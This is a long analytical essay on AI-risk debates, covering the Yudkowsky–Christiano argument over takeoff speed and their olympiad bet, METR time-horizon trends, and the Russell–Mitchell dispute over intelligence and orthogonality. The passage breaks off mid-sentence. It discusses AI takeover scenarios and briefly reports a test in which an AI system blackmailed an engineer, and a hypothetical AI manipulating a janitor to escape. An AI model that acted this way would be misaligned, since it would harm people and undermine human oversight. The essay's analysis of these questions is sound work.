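Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that would separate their views and did not find a good one. In the same autumn of 2021, on the same Discord server, Yudkowsky also argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Both men thought that badly aligned AI could kill everyone. They disagreed about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and mainly about whether weaker AI would already have transformed the world by then. They ended up agreeing on one question, and each gave a probability for it.

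Whether takeoff is fast or slow affects what people should do now. Scott Alexander explains in his Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if one team suddenly gets far ahead, it controls what happens next, so its technical preparation matters most. The slower the takeoff, the more it matters to have people who can steer governments and companies through a stream of new technologies.

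### What "slow" meant

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives two definitions of a slow takeoff. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defined it by the order of events, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling.

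An economy that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the world today) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

China's economy grew only about 15% a year in the best years of its boom. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years in which the whole world's economy grows faster than that. Such a takeoff may be over within a decade, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

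The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI raises world output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reader replied with a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures run as follows:

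| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and slight ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, but the economy would look normal until year 2, three years before output doubles in twelve months.

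Tom Davidson, who modelled this kind of takeoff in detail, thinks "slow" is a misnomer. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

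### "Continuous" and "before"

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read Christiano's essay in the chat and commented on it passage by passage. He first objected that it misdescribed his side. Christiano had written that, in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until the AI killed everybody within seconds, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth. Whether his scenario fits Christiano's definition depends on what counts as world output. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system to its own purposes, and in that case he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

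He also disputed the inference that continuous progress in technology has continuous effects. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If the multiplication factor is 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 million. A difference of 0.002 in the factor separates a reaction that dies out from one that runs away, even though the underlying physics is continuous. Yudkowsky could therefore accept that AI technology improves in small steps and still expect its effects to arrive all at once.

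Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed but thought "before" might mean a month or an hour, while Christiano meant years.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the foundation Open Philanthropy, joined Yudkowsky and Christiano a few days later and pointed out that they were closer on speed than they seemed. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years, and Christiano expected about a couple of years. Christiano then said that an AI that could *foom* (their word for improving itself explosively) in two hours must come after one that could foom in two years, and Yudkowsky replied "well, we surely agree there!" They disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier, which would give it time to finish before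 the faster one existed. Otherwise, the faster one would overtake it.

Christiano imagined a smooth graph on which the time an AI needs to foom halves every year or so. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the explosion would begin with the slower systems. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to something small once AI passed some threshold, and Christiano thought this was probably the main disagreement. This disagreement is much narrower than "slow or fast", and the participants identified it themselves. But nobody can measure the time to foom for a system that cannot foom.

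### Is economic output the right measure?

Christiano used output because he wanted a single number that would reflect AI's importance whatever form it took. Yudkowsky thought output would reflect very little of it. He said researchers had designed Covid vaccines within days and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell them, so faster design would not help much. Nor could AI lower the price of houses where building them is illegal. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

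Christiano replied that housing and healthcare were the wrong industries to look at. He expected the growth to come from factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if AI sped up the whole process of making chips, with no human bottleneck left, that would look more like part of a foom than he usually imagined, even if it raised world output by only 10%.

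The measure can also understate improvements in AI. If AI makes half of everything people buy ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged, the same basket of goods costs 55% of what it did, and measured output rises by a factor of 1.8. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs about 50% and measured output rises by a factor of about 2, though the AI may be vastly more capable. AI could therefore improve enormously without output doubling in four years, and Christiano would be wrong by his own definition even if the technology advanced as smoothly as he expected.

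Christiano had assumed that someone who expected a world-ending AI to appear suddenly would also expect a hugely profitable one to appear suddenly. By the end of the first night, he understood that Yudkowsky did not, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold back the profits. Much of their apparent disagreement about the coming years disappeared, which made it harder to find something to bet on.

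### Why Yudkowsky expected a break

Yudkowsky relied most on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He argued that evolution produced this difference with relatively few genes, so for some possible minds a small addition to the design must greatly increase generality. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of an AI useful, so an AI's usefulness should rise more evenly.

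They then argued about whether the human brain is mostly a larger version of the chimpanzee's, as Christiano believed. Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether his views on takeoff would change if that were true. He said they would, which makes it a crux by his own account. But he had misunderstood her question, which was about the change from chimpanzees to humans. He had been explaining why our ancestors became intelligent when elephants and dinosaurs did not. They discovered the misunderstanding about 45 minutes later, and he apologised.

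Yudkowsky's other examples were inventions. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency that contained 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile worked on prototypes that accounted for a tiny part of the spending on transport and weapons. Someone might similarly build the decisive AI apart from the main work of an industry that was investing trillions.

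Christiano thought this described how inventions begin but not how they become important. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was an industry with many competitors. He said Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would be like nuclear weapons, while he himself expected it to be like computers, cars, trains and nearly everything else. Even the atomic bomb took years of work, tens of billions of dollars and a country that accounted for more than a third of the world's spending on munitions.

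Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, which Yudkowsky considered a shock to anyone who expected smooth progress. Christiano thought he was exaggerating the jump, and went through the published ratings to show it. He first put DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. The figure rose to about ten years as he corrected his calculation in public, and he admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He still explained the jump by how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind. That explanation fits the facts, but the concession hurt his case.

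### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved people like Christiano wrong, without making predictions of his own. He offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose, such as the income from coding models, benchmark scores or wages. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the years before the end, and that he would extend an ordinary trend for a few years, as Christiano would.

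Most of the candidates failed for reasons that had little to do with who was right:

| Proposed question | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Will the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, grow smoothly or in jumps? | Slow adoption could smooth the income even if the model improved in jumps, and competition could keep income far below the value produced. |
| Will Nvidia lose its large profit margin on AI chips? | Christiano thought so, but Yudkowsky had no opposing prediction. |
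| Will the time from beginner to superhuman keep getting shorter from one skill to the next? | Both expected it to. |
| Will at least some of a set of benchmark trends break upwards? | Christiano also expected some breaks, and they did not agree on how many would count. |
| Will world output grow by 10% in a year before AI ends the world? | Yudkowsky could not win until the world was ending. |

(Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world. Christiano's guess was a poor one, but it tells us nothing about takeoff, because he had been betting against the market and not against Yudkowsky.)

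Christiano later worded the growth bet precisely, and one copy of his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* preserves the wording. He gave at least a 25% chance that the world would have four consecutive years of more than 10% real growth before 2045, clearly because of automation. This is a lower bar than his definition of a slow takeoff, since four years of 10% growth compound to only 46%. Yudkowsky would win if the world came so close to the end that four such years could no longer happen, for example if growth jumped from under 10% to 50%. Christiano found it unsatisfying that this could not pay out until right before the end.

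Yudkowsky also named events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own, including good but not exceptional programmers earning $10 million a year and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a single model until people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. So Yudkowsky had partly misjudged Christiano's view, as Christiano had misjudged Yudkowsky's view about profits.

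### The olympiad forecast

In September Christiano had mentioned, almost in passing, that they could bet on how long AI would take to go from a median high-school student to a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. He and Yudkowsky returned to the idea in November, and early in 2022 Christiano published the resulting bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

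Yudkowsky had said there was at least a 16% chance of an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test in which an AI competes for a gold medal. He then noticed that its rules required the developers to publish the program's code before the contest. A system might be good enough to win gold and still fail that requirement, so he restated his forecast as more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

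Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and revised his guess several times. His main forecast was a 4% chance that, for one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". He then wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem.'" He summed up the disagreement as a probability below 8% for himself and above 16% for Yudkowsky that an AI could win a gold medal in one of those four years, under the time limits of the Grand Challenge. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

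Christiano set a rule to prevent an argument about which problem was hardest. It would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He made these exceptions because machines can solve some kinds of problem by routine calculation even though most students fail them.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, for 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some of the solutions took days, far longer than contestants get. The systems solved problem 6, which only five students did. But Christiano's rule made problem 3 the hardest, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems had not solved problem 3.

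In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, earning 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8%. Both systems failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under his rule. He had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that.

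Readers had followed the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on events, in a market titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. On the market's page, one bettor had promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. When OpenAI made its announcement, a commenter under Christiano's post thought it did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was pretty close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another said it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. A later comment reports that the market resolved to yes and that Christiano, who had lost, confirmed the result.

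### How much one result can change

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one *bit* of credit, a factor of two, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. By this reckoning, a reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A reader who had been 90% confident in Christiano would fall to 82%. It would take seven independent results like this one, all in Yudkowsky's favour, to bring that reader from 90% to below 10%.

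Doubling Yudkowsky's weight, a one-bit update, may be too much. A commenter proposed raising it by about 5% instead, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Another objection in the comments was that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, which was imperfect evidence about whose model of AI was right. Christiano replied that neither of them had particularly careful views, and he moved his recommendation into a footnote.

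Neither man looks like a good forecaster of mathematical AI, since Yudkowsky had also put the odds at about five to one against the event. In early 2022 one Manifold bettor pushed the market's price down from 58% to 40%, and even 40% scores better than either man's forecast. Christiano had also agreed, uneasily, that most people who worked on deep learning would probably have given the event more than a 16% chance.

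Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts set the pace of progress more than steady scaling of models does. He also noted two limits on this evidence. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in a crowded field, and the two men were optimistic about similar methods.

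The first of these updates seems better supported than the second. The question was when AI would win gold, whereas a takeoff forecast is about how abruptly AI's powers increase. The best score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, which is quick but hardly a sudden jump. Yudkowsky won because AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but the scores suggest that it improved fairly continuously, as Christiano thinks technologies do. After the result, one commenter wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". They remembered that people had conflated long timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

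### The trend lines up to 2026

Yudkowsky had warned that people can always draw a line through the past and say that events followed it. This soon happened with the olympiad. The post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* relies on the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The post starts from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 20 minutes at 80% success. It allows for nine months of progress since o3, including six for the delay between a laboratory first using a model and releasing it, and assumes that the horizon in mathematics doubles every three months. Three doublings give 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have on average for each problem.

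A reply said that "was predictable" suggested somebody had adjusted the calculation after the event. That suspicion is reasonable because, although the trend was real, the forecast depended on choices that nobody had published beforehand. With METR's measured doubling time of about seven months since 2019, the same nine months give a horizon of 49 minutes, which is too short. A doubling time of four months gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough.

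The trend has since become steeper. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at a little over four months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

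Christiano's side can point out that models' horizons grew from minutes to hours to days, and that each model was somewhat better than the last. He had said that capabilities would climb through the human range rather than leap over it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that a line fitted to the years before 2024 would have badly underestimated the horizons of 2026, and that the measurement is becoming unreliable just as the values become alarming. He had said that people looking back would always find a pre-critical system in the history. Both readings fit the data, because the horizon measures what AI can do and their dispute is about what happens once it can do its own research. In the logs, Christiano expected AI's output to double about once a year until AI took over most of the work of improving AI, then in six months, then in three. The doubling time of METR's horizon has also shortened,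 but this doesn't confirm his sequence, because doing longer tasks is not the same as producing more output.

World output does not yet provide clearer evidence, since it still grows by roughly 3% a year. Under Christiano's definition, if output were to double during 2031, a slow takeoff would require an earlier four-year doubling to finish by the end of 2030, so growth would have to average 19% a year from the start of 2027. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years should therefore probably predict a "fast" takeoff, however smoothly the models improve, because weaker AI would not have time to spread through the economy. One commentator has argued that recent progress makes a fast takeoff more likely because it shortens the time left. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that his prediction would be wrong if the explosion came in 2025 and not decades later.

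### What a forecast can settle

In the transcripts, both men could claim AlphaGo as evidence because neither had written down beforehand what would count against him. The olympiad forecast had a date, a threshold and two probabilities, so strangers could score it without asking either man what he had meant. The precise terms also made it harder to exaggerate Christiano's loss, since the rule for the hardest problem shows he was right that solving it would be harder than winning the medal. Forecasters have to settle disputes about words in advance, and these two spent most of their effort agreeing on what counts as output, as "hardest" and as an AI that exists.

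But they could bet only on disagreements about the near future, and they found few. Christiano wrote that they had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make some surprising predictions of his own, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Cotra had asked in September how this could be, since two people who expect such different endings ought to differ somewhere along the way. Yudkowsky answered that the difference lies in a threshold, below which the world looks much as any competent forecaster would expect. Even ten more years in which AI became a big deal without any dramatic breakthrough would surprise him only mildly. Christiano accepted that a crux might be of this kind, but said that Yudkowsky should then not claim that his view had made great predictions.

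## The 2021 Russell–Mitchell debate and the meaning of intelligence

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months agreeing on the wording of one forecast, but speakers in a staged debate argue about a sentence somebody else wrote, usually in less than an hour. Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell had 48 minutes in Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), a podcast episode from a Canadian charity that organises public debates. Russell argued for the motion, which was the episode's title followed by "of our time". Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and author of a popular book on what AI can and cannot do, argued against it.

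### The case for and against the motion

According to a short account of the episode published by the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell served, Russell compared the makers of AI to King Midas. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that his food and his family did too. This repeated Russell's complaint from the Facebook thread about fixed objectives such as maximising clicks, which give no weight to anything left out of them. He wanted a new foundation for AI, and said that nobody knows how long it would take to build or how much time is left.

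Mitchell replied that "true AI" was too far off to be a near-term existential risk, since seventy years of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought. She said we don't yet understand our own intelligence, which includes common sense and much else. She was more concerned about surveillance, racial and gender bias, and the use of untrustworthy systems.

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, wrote later that year that much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. If a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task someone gave it, she said, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue goals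 that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to fit everything we mean by "good" into one objective chosen in advance.

### Two readings of "intelligent"

Mitchell discusses Russell's definition of intelligence in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Roughly, an entity is intelligent if it chooses the actions it should expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The definition doesn't restrict what those objectives are. In a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Russell wrote that machines have no objectives of their own, that people give them objectives, and that a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve the one it is given. Under this definition, the idea of a highly intelligent machine with a disastrous goal is coherent.

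Mitchell thinks intelligence includes understanding people well enough to know what they really want. A machine that wrecked the world to carry out a trivial request would fail that standard, however good it was at getting things done.

Flint thought Russell and Mitchell were each describing something real. Russell used "intelligence" to mean the power to influence the future flexibly, in the service of many goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly, benevolent or helpful. A corporation that ruthlessly pursues one narrow goal has Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's, and a dog or a horse that responds to its owner's moods has Mitchell's kind but not much of Russell's. Flint concluded that they did not really disagree about powerful autonomous systems or the danger from them, and had only used one word for two things. He wished they had debated whether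 systems with only Russell's kind of intelligence would threaten humanity's existence.

This is a commentator's inference, and Flint was already worried about AI. He admitted that Mitchell's usage may be closer to ordinary English than Russell's, which he preferred. But his description of her sense changes it. She had talked about *understanding* what people mean, which is different from being friendly, since a good confidence trickster understands people very well. A reader who replied to Flint noticed the difference, writing that a capable AI could probably tell what we say from what we mean without correcting the goals that training had given it. People do something similar when they learn that their parents wanted them to have different desires and keep the ones they have.

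### Barring the word

Mitchell had good reason to welcome the method of elimination, because her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) recommends something like it. She cites Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they needed to prove. He advised them to call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Chalmers's use of G in place of "intelligence" works the same way.

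Suppose we bar "intelligent", "superintelligent" and "true AI", along with "common sense", which has problems of its own. These are some of the claims that remain, with each speaker's answer as far as their statements from those years show it:

| Claim without the barred words | Russell | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that used up the universe's energy on a simple task would lack something that ordinary people have. | Yes | Yes |
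| A machine can do serious harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective. | Yes | Yes |
| It is very hard to write down in advance everything that people care about. | Yes | Yes |
| A machine could outdo people at nearly every task and still treat their lives as worthless. | Yes | Doubts it |
| Such a machine is close enough that people should prepare for it now. | Yes | No |

The first three lines support Flint. Whether he is right about the rest depends on the fourth. If Mitchell was only refusing to compliment such a machine by calling it intelligent, she should answer that it could exist under some other name. She and Russell would then disagree only about when it could be built. But if she thinks that nobody could build it, they disagree about which machines are possible.

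Russell and Mitchell may have disagreed less about timing than it seemed in the debate. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". She quotes Russell as saying that superintelligent AI will probably arrive in his children's lifetime, which may also be many decades. Part of the difference is that the motion was about the *quest* for true AI. Russell argued that researchers are building on the wrong foundation now, which could be dangerous even if the result is fifty years away.

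Mitchell's estimate was longer because she thinks people mistake success on a narrow task for a first step towards general ability. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

### Can the goals come apart from the ability?

Mitchell had already answered the fourth line in a 2019 article, which replied to Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the people. She argued that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. In her view, a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and it would pursue them with the common sense, values and social judgment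 "without which general intelligence cannot exist". She added that she could not prove this.

Mitchell told an interviewer around the same time that the newspaper had written the headline on her article, and that she objected to how Russell and Bostrom understood intelligence, not to their worrying. When the interviewer asked whether Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips failed as a thought experiment or only as something people might actually build, she said "either".

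Two months after the debate, Jeremie Harris, a podcast host who is worried about AI himself, published a conversation with Melanie Mitchell, *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). He asked her what the people on his side were missing. She said that Bostrom held intelligence to be orthogonal to objectives and values, "and I just don't believe that at all". She would bet that no machine could match human abilities without growing up in the human social world.

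Flint's diagnosis is too strong, because a substantive disagreement about the orthogonality thesis remains once the definitions are settled. He was right that Russell and Mitchell used "intelligence" differently, and they may have spent much of the debate on that difference. But Mitchell chose her definition because she believes that the things it combines can't exist separately, and adopting Russell's definition would not change that belief.

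It is less clear how far Mitchell disagrees with Bostrom. Her 2021 paper quotes him as claiming that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal". The full sentence, which she quotes in a later column, includes "in principle" and uses "more or less" twice. The shortened quotation sounds like a claim about the machines we can expect, but Bostrom claimed only that such combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint about how people use the idea. The usual arguments show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is inconsistent or ruled out by physics. This is a very weak thesis, and the name "orthogonality" suggests something stronger.

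Mitchell's evidence bears mainly on the stronger version. She cites research on *embodied cognition*, the theory that thinking depends on the body. The brain structures that control thought are richly linked to those that control the senses and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to be based on physical ones. She infers that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating "pure rationality" from emotion and culture. But these sciences study humans and other animals that evolved on Earth. They can show that our abilities and values are closely linked without showing that every mind must be built like ours. The paper is more cautious than the interview. It says only that it's "not at all clear" that the attributes can be separated, and lists the question among those still open.

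Mitchell also attacked the idea that people could "insert" an objective into an intelligent machine, a criticism that applies to Russell, who had written of feeding objectives into machines. But some of those most worried about AI agree with her that nobody knows how to insert a goal, and consider that a large part of the danger. Once both sides accept that a machine's goals will come from its training, they can stop arguing about "insert" and ask what goals training will produce.

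The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon drew another distinction, between *instrumental* intelligence, or skill in finding means to a given goal, and *general* intelligence, which also allows a thinker to question the goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that changing one's goals need not be a sign of greater intelligence. He argued that people try out different aims partly because they don't clearly know what they want, while a paperclip machine has a clear goal and won't be diverted from it. This is a fair answer to the view that a clever machine would outgrow a silly goal, but it doesn't address Mitchell's claim that a machine brought up in a way that made it generally capable would not have acquired such a goal.

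### What she conceded

Harris thought that Mitchell was criticising a crude version of Russell's argument. He said that a system able to find solutions nobody had thought of might find "dangerously creative" ones, whose harm is much harder to see than killing everybody. Mitchell said that she had not seen that subtlety in Russell, but called it a good counter-argument to her own. She gave Bitcoin as an example, because its brilliant inventors may not have foreseen how much its mining would damage the environment.

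This concession weakens her own case, so it is strong evidence, and it makes the fourth line of the table more precise. She accepted that capable people and machines can cause disasters by overlooking side effects, but she rejected the idea of a machine with superhuman ability that does something *obviously* monstrous because nobody told it not to. She also thought the greater danger lay in giving autonomy to machines that are not intelligent at all, and gave the stock-market "flash crash" as an example.

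### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Mitchell told Harris that Russell's climate machine "wouldn't have any sense that human life is valuable to humans". That describes a lack of understanding, which Thorstad distinguishes from a lack of motivation.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws the same distinction in *Munk AI debate* (2023), which he wrote after Mitchell took part in another Munk debate that year. He argues that "common sense" covers both what is the case, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and what one ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. A high-functioning sociopath is good at the first kind and aware of the second, but the second does not move him. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort and find new technical ideas.

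If we avoid the term "common sense" and apply his distinction, Mitchell's example from the debate becomes ambiguous. The machine that burned up the universe may have misunderstood the request, or understood it and not cared. Her objection works if the machine misunderstood, because a machine that misunderstood so badly would surely fail at many other tasks too, but it has little force if the machine understood and didn't care. Harris pointed out that a machine trying to escape by manipulating, say, a janitor would need to understand the janitor's mind. The scenarios people fear most therefore assume that the machine has much of what Mitchell asks for.

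Harris had also raised the example of sociopaths, citing Hitler. Mitchell did not think the comparison was valid. She said that sociopaths have emotions and grow up among other people like everyone else, though with some deficit, and that they can be fairly intelligent and do great damage. Her answer concedes more than she seems to have noticed, because it allows that a social upbringing can produce an intelligent person who does not care about others as most people do. She is still left with a weaker but worthwhile position, that understanding and motivation usually develop together. Most children learn that hitting hurts, and learn to mind that it does, in the same years and from the same people. A machine that learned about people by living and working with them might also learn both at once.

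Russell and Mitchell both want machines to learn values from people. The machines Russell proposed in the Facebook thread are uncertain about their objective and would learn it by watching people. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Mitchell doubts that this can teach anything as dependent on context as kindness or truthfulness until machines can form humanlike concepts. Russell's method has two steps, inferring what people want and making that the machine's objective, and engineers can get either one wrong. Mitchell expects any generally capable machine to do both, so the safety that Russell wants researchers to design would largely follow from capability.

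### After language models

Language models have weakened the example that started the debate, a machine that takes a climate target as permission to exterminate humanity. Answers like the one GPT-4o gave Thorstad about curing cancer suggest that a capable system would not *read* an instruction that way, and Mitchell was right on that point. But the models got their grasp of meaning largely from text, without a body or a childhood, which her account of intelligence had made seem unlikely. She could reply that the text is itself a product of human culture, and that learning from it is a kind of upbringing.

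Their grasp is also uneven. Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed its limits in Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, in which one speaker describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. The chatbot goes first, so the speaker sees its choice and wins every time. When the speaker asks how, the chatbot guesses that the speaker must be good at reading robot minds. Such examples go out of date quickly, and a newer model may well notice the trick.

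The evidence on motivation is mixed. Some people who follow alignment research think that current methods work remarkably well because a model learns a detailed concept of goodness from human writing, so developers only have to train it to act on that concept. If so, understanding makes the right motivation easier to instil, which is close to Mitchell's view, except that it doesn't require a body. But the system that blackmailed an engineer in the test Russell cited must have understood, in some working sense, that the man would want to keep his secret, and it used that understanding against him. The test was artificial and the cause is disputed, but it is hard to describe the blackmail as a failure to understand people.

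Those who defend the orthogonality thesis have therefore stopped relying on examples of machines that misunderstand. *Orthogonality*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a dialogue between two birds whose species cares deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest. One bird thinks that advanced aliens would eventually adopt the correct number, since it would take them almost no effort. The other can imagine aliens wanting to change, but asks why they would pick those exact changes. The aliens might understand the birds completely and still have no reason to adopt the correct number, however easy it was, unless they cared about it at least a little.

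The parable is an argument against the view that intelligence alone leads to human values. Mitchell thinks machines will get their values from us as they learn, whereas the aliens in the parable never learned anything from the birds. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes an intermediate position. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that strange minds are possible. It denies only that we should expect a system that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to a narrow goal left over from training. Someone could agree with all of that and still side with Russell on the motion, because a machine that gives up a narrow goal might not replace it with one that is good for people.

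## The 2023 Munk debate on whether AI is an existential threat

On 22 June 2023, two years after her argument with Russell, Mitchell opposed a similar motion before a live audience: "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". She and LeCun, who was still at Facebook's parent company Meta, debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who does research on machine learning. Three months earlier, Tegmark had led a public call for a pause in training more powerful systems. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and many people who had never thought about AI risk were arguing about it. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the event sold out Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall.

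Rudyard Griffiths, who runs the series, moderated. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. The audience voted before and after the debate. In a Munk debate, the side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

Griffiths also interviewed each speaker before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. They are a better record of each speaker's views than Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording that often omits the speaker's name and misidentifies LeCun as "John".

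### Extinction or a permanent setback

Griffiths told Tegmark that an existential risk generally means either the end of human civilisation or a setback from which civilisation never returns to its earlier course. He gave Mitchell much the same definition and said that the organisers had deliberately set a high bar. She replied that an existential risk, "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity", was such an extreme idea that people should be careful about putting it forward. His definition also covered a civilisation that survives but never recovers, while she spoke only of extinction, and neither mentioned the difference.

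Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe us out:

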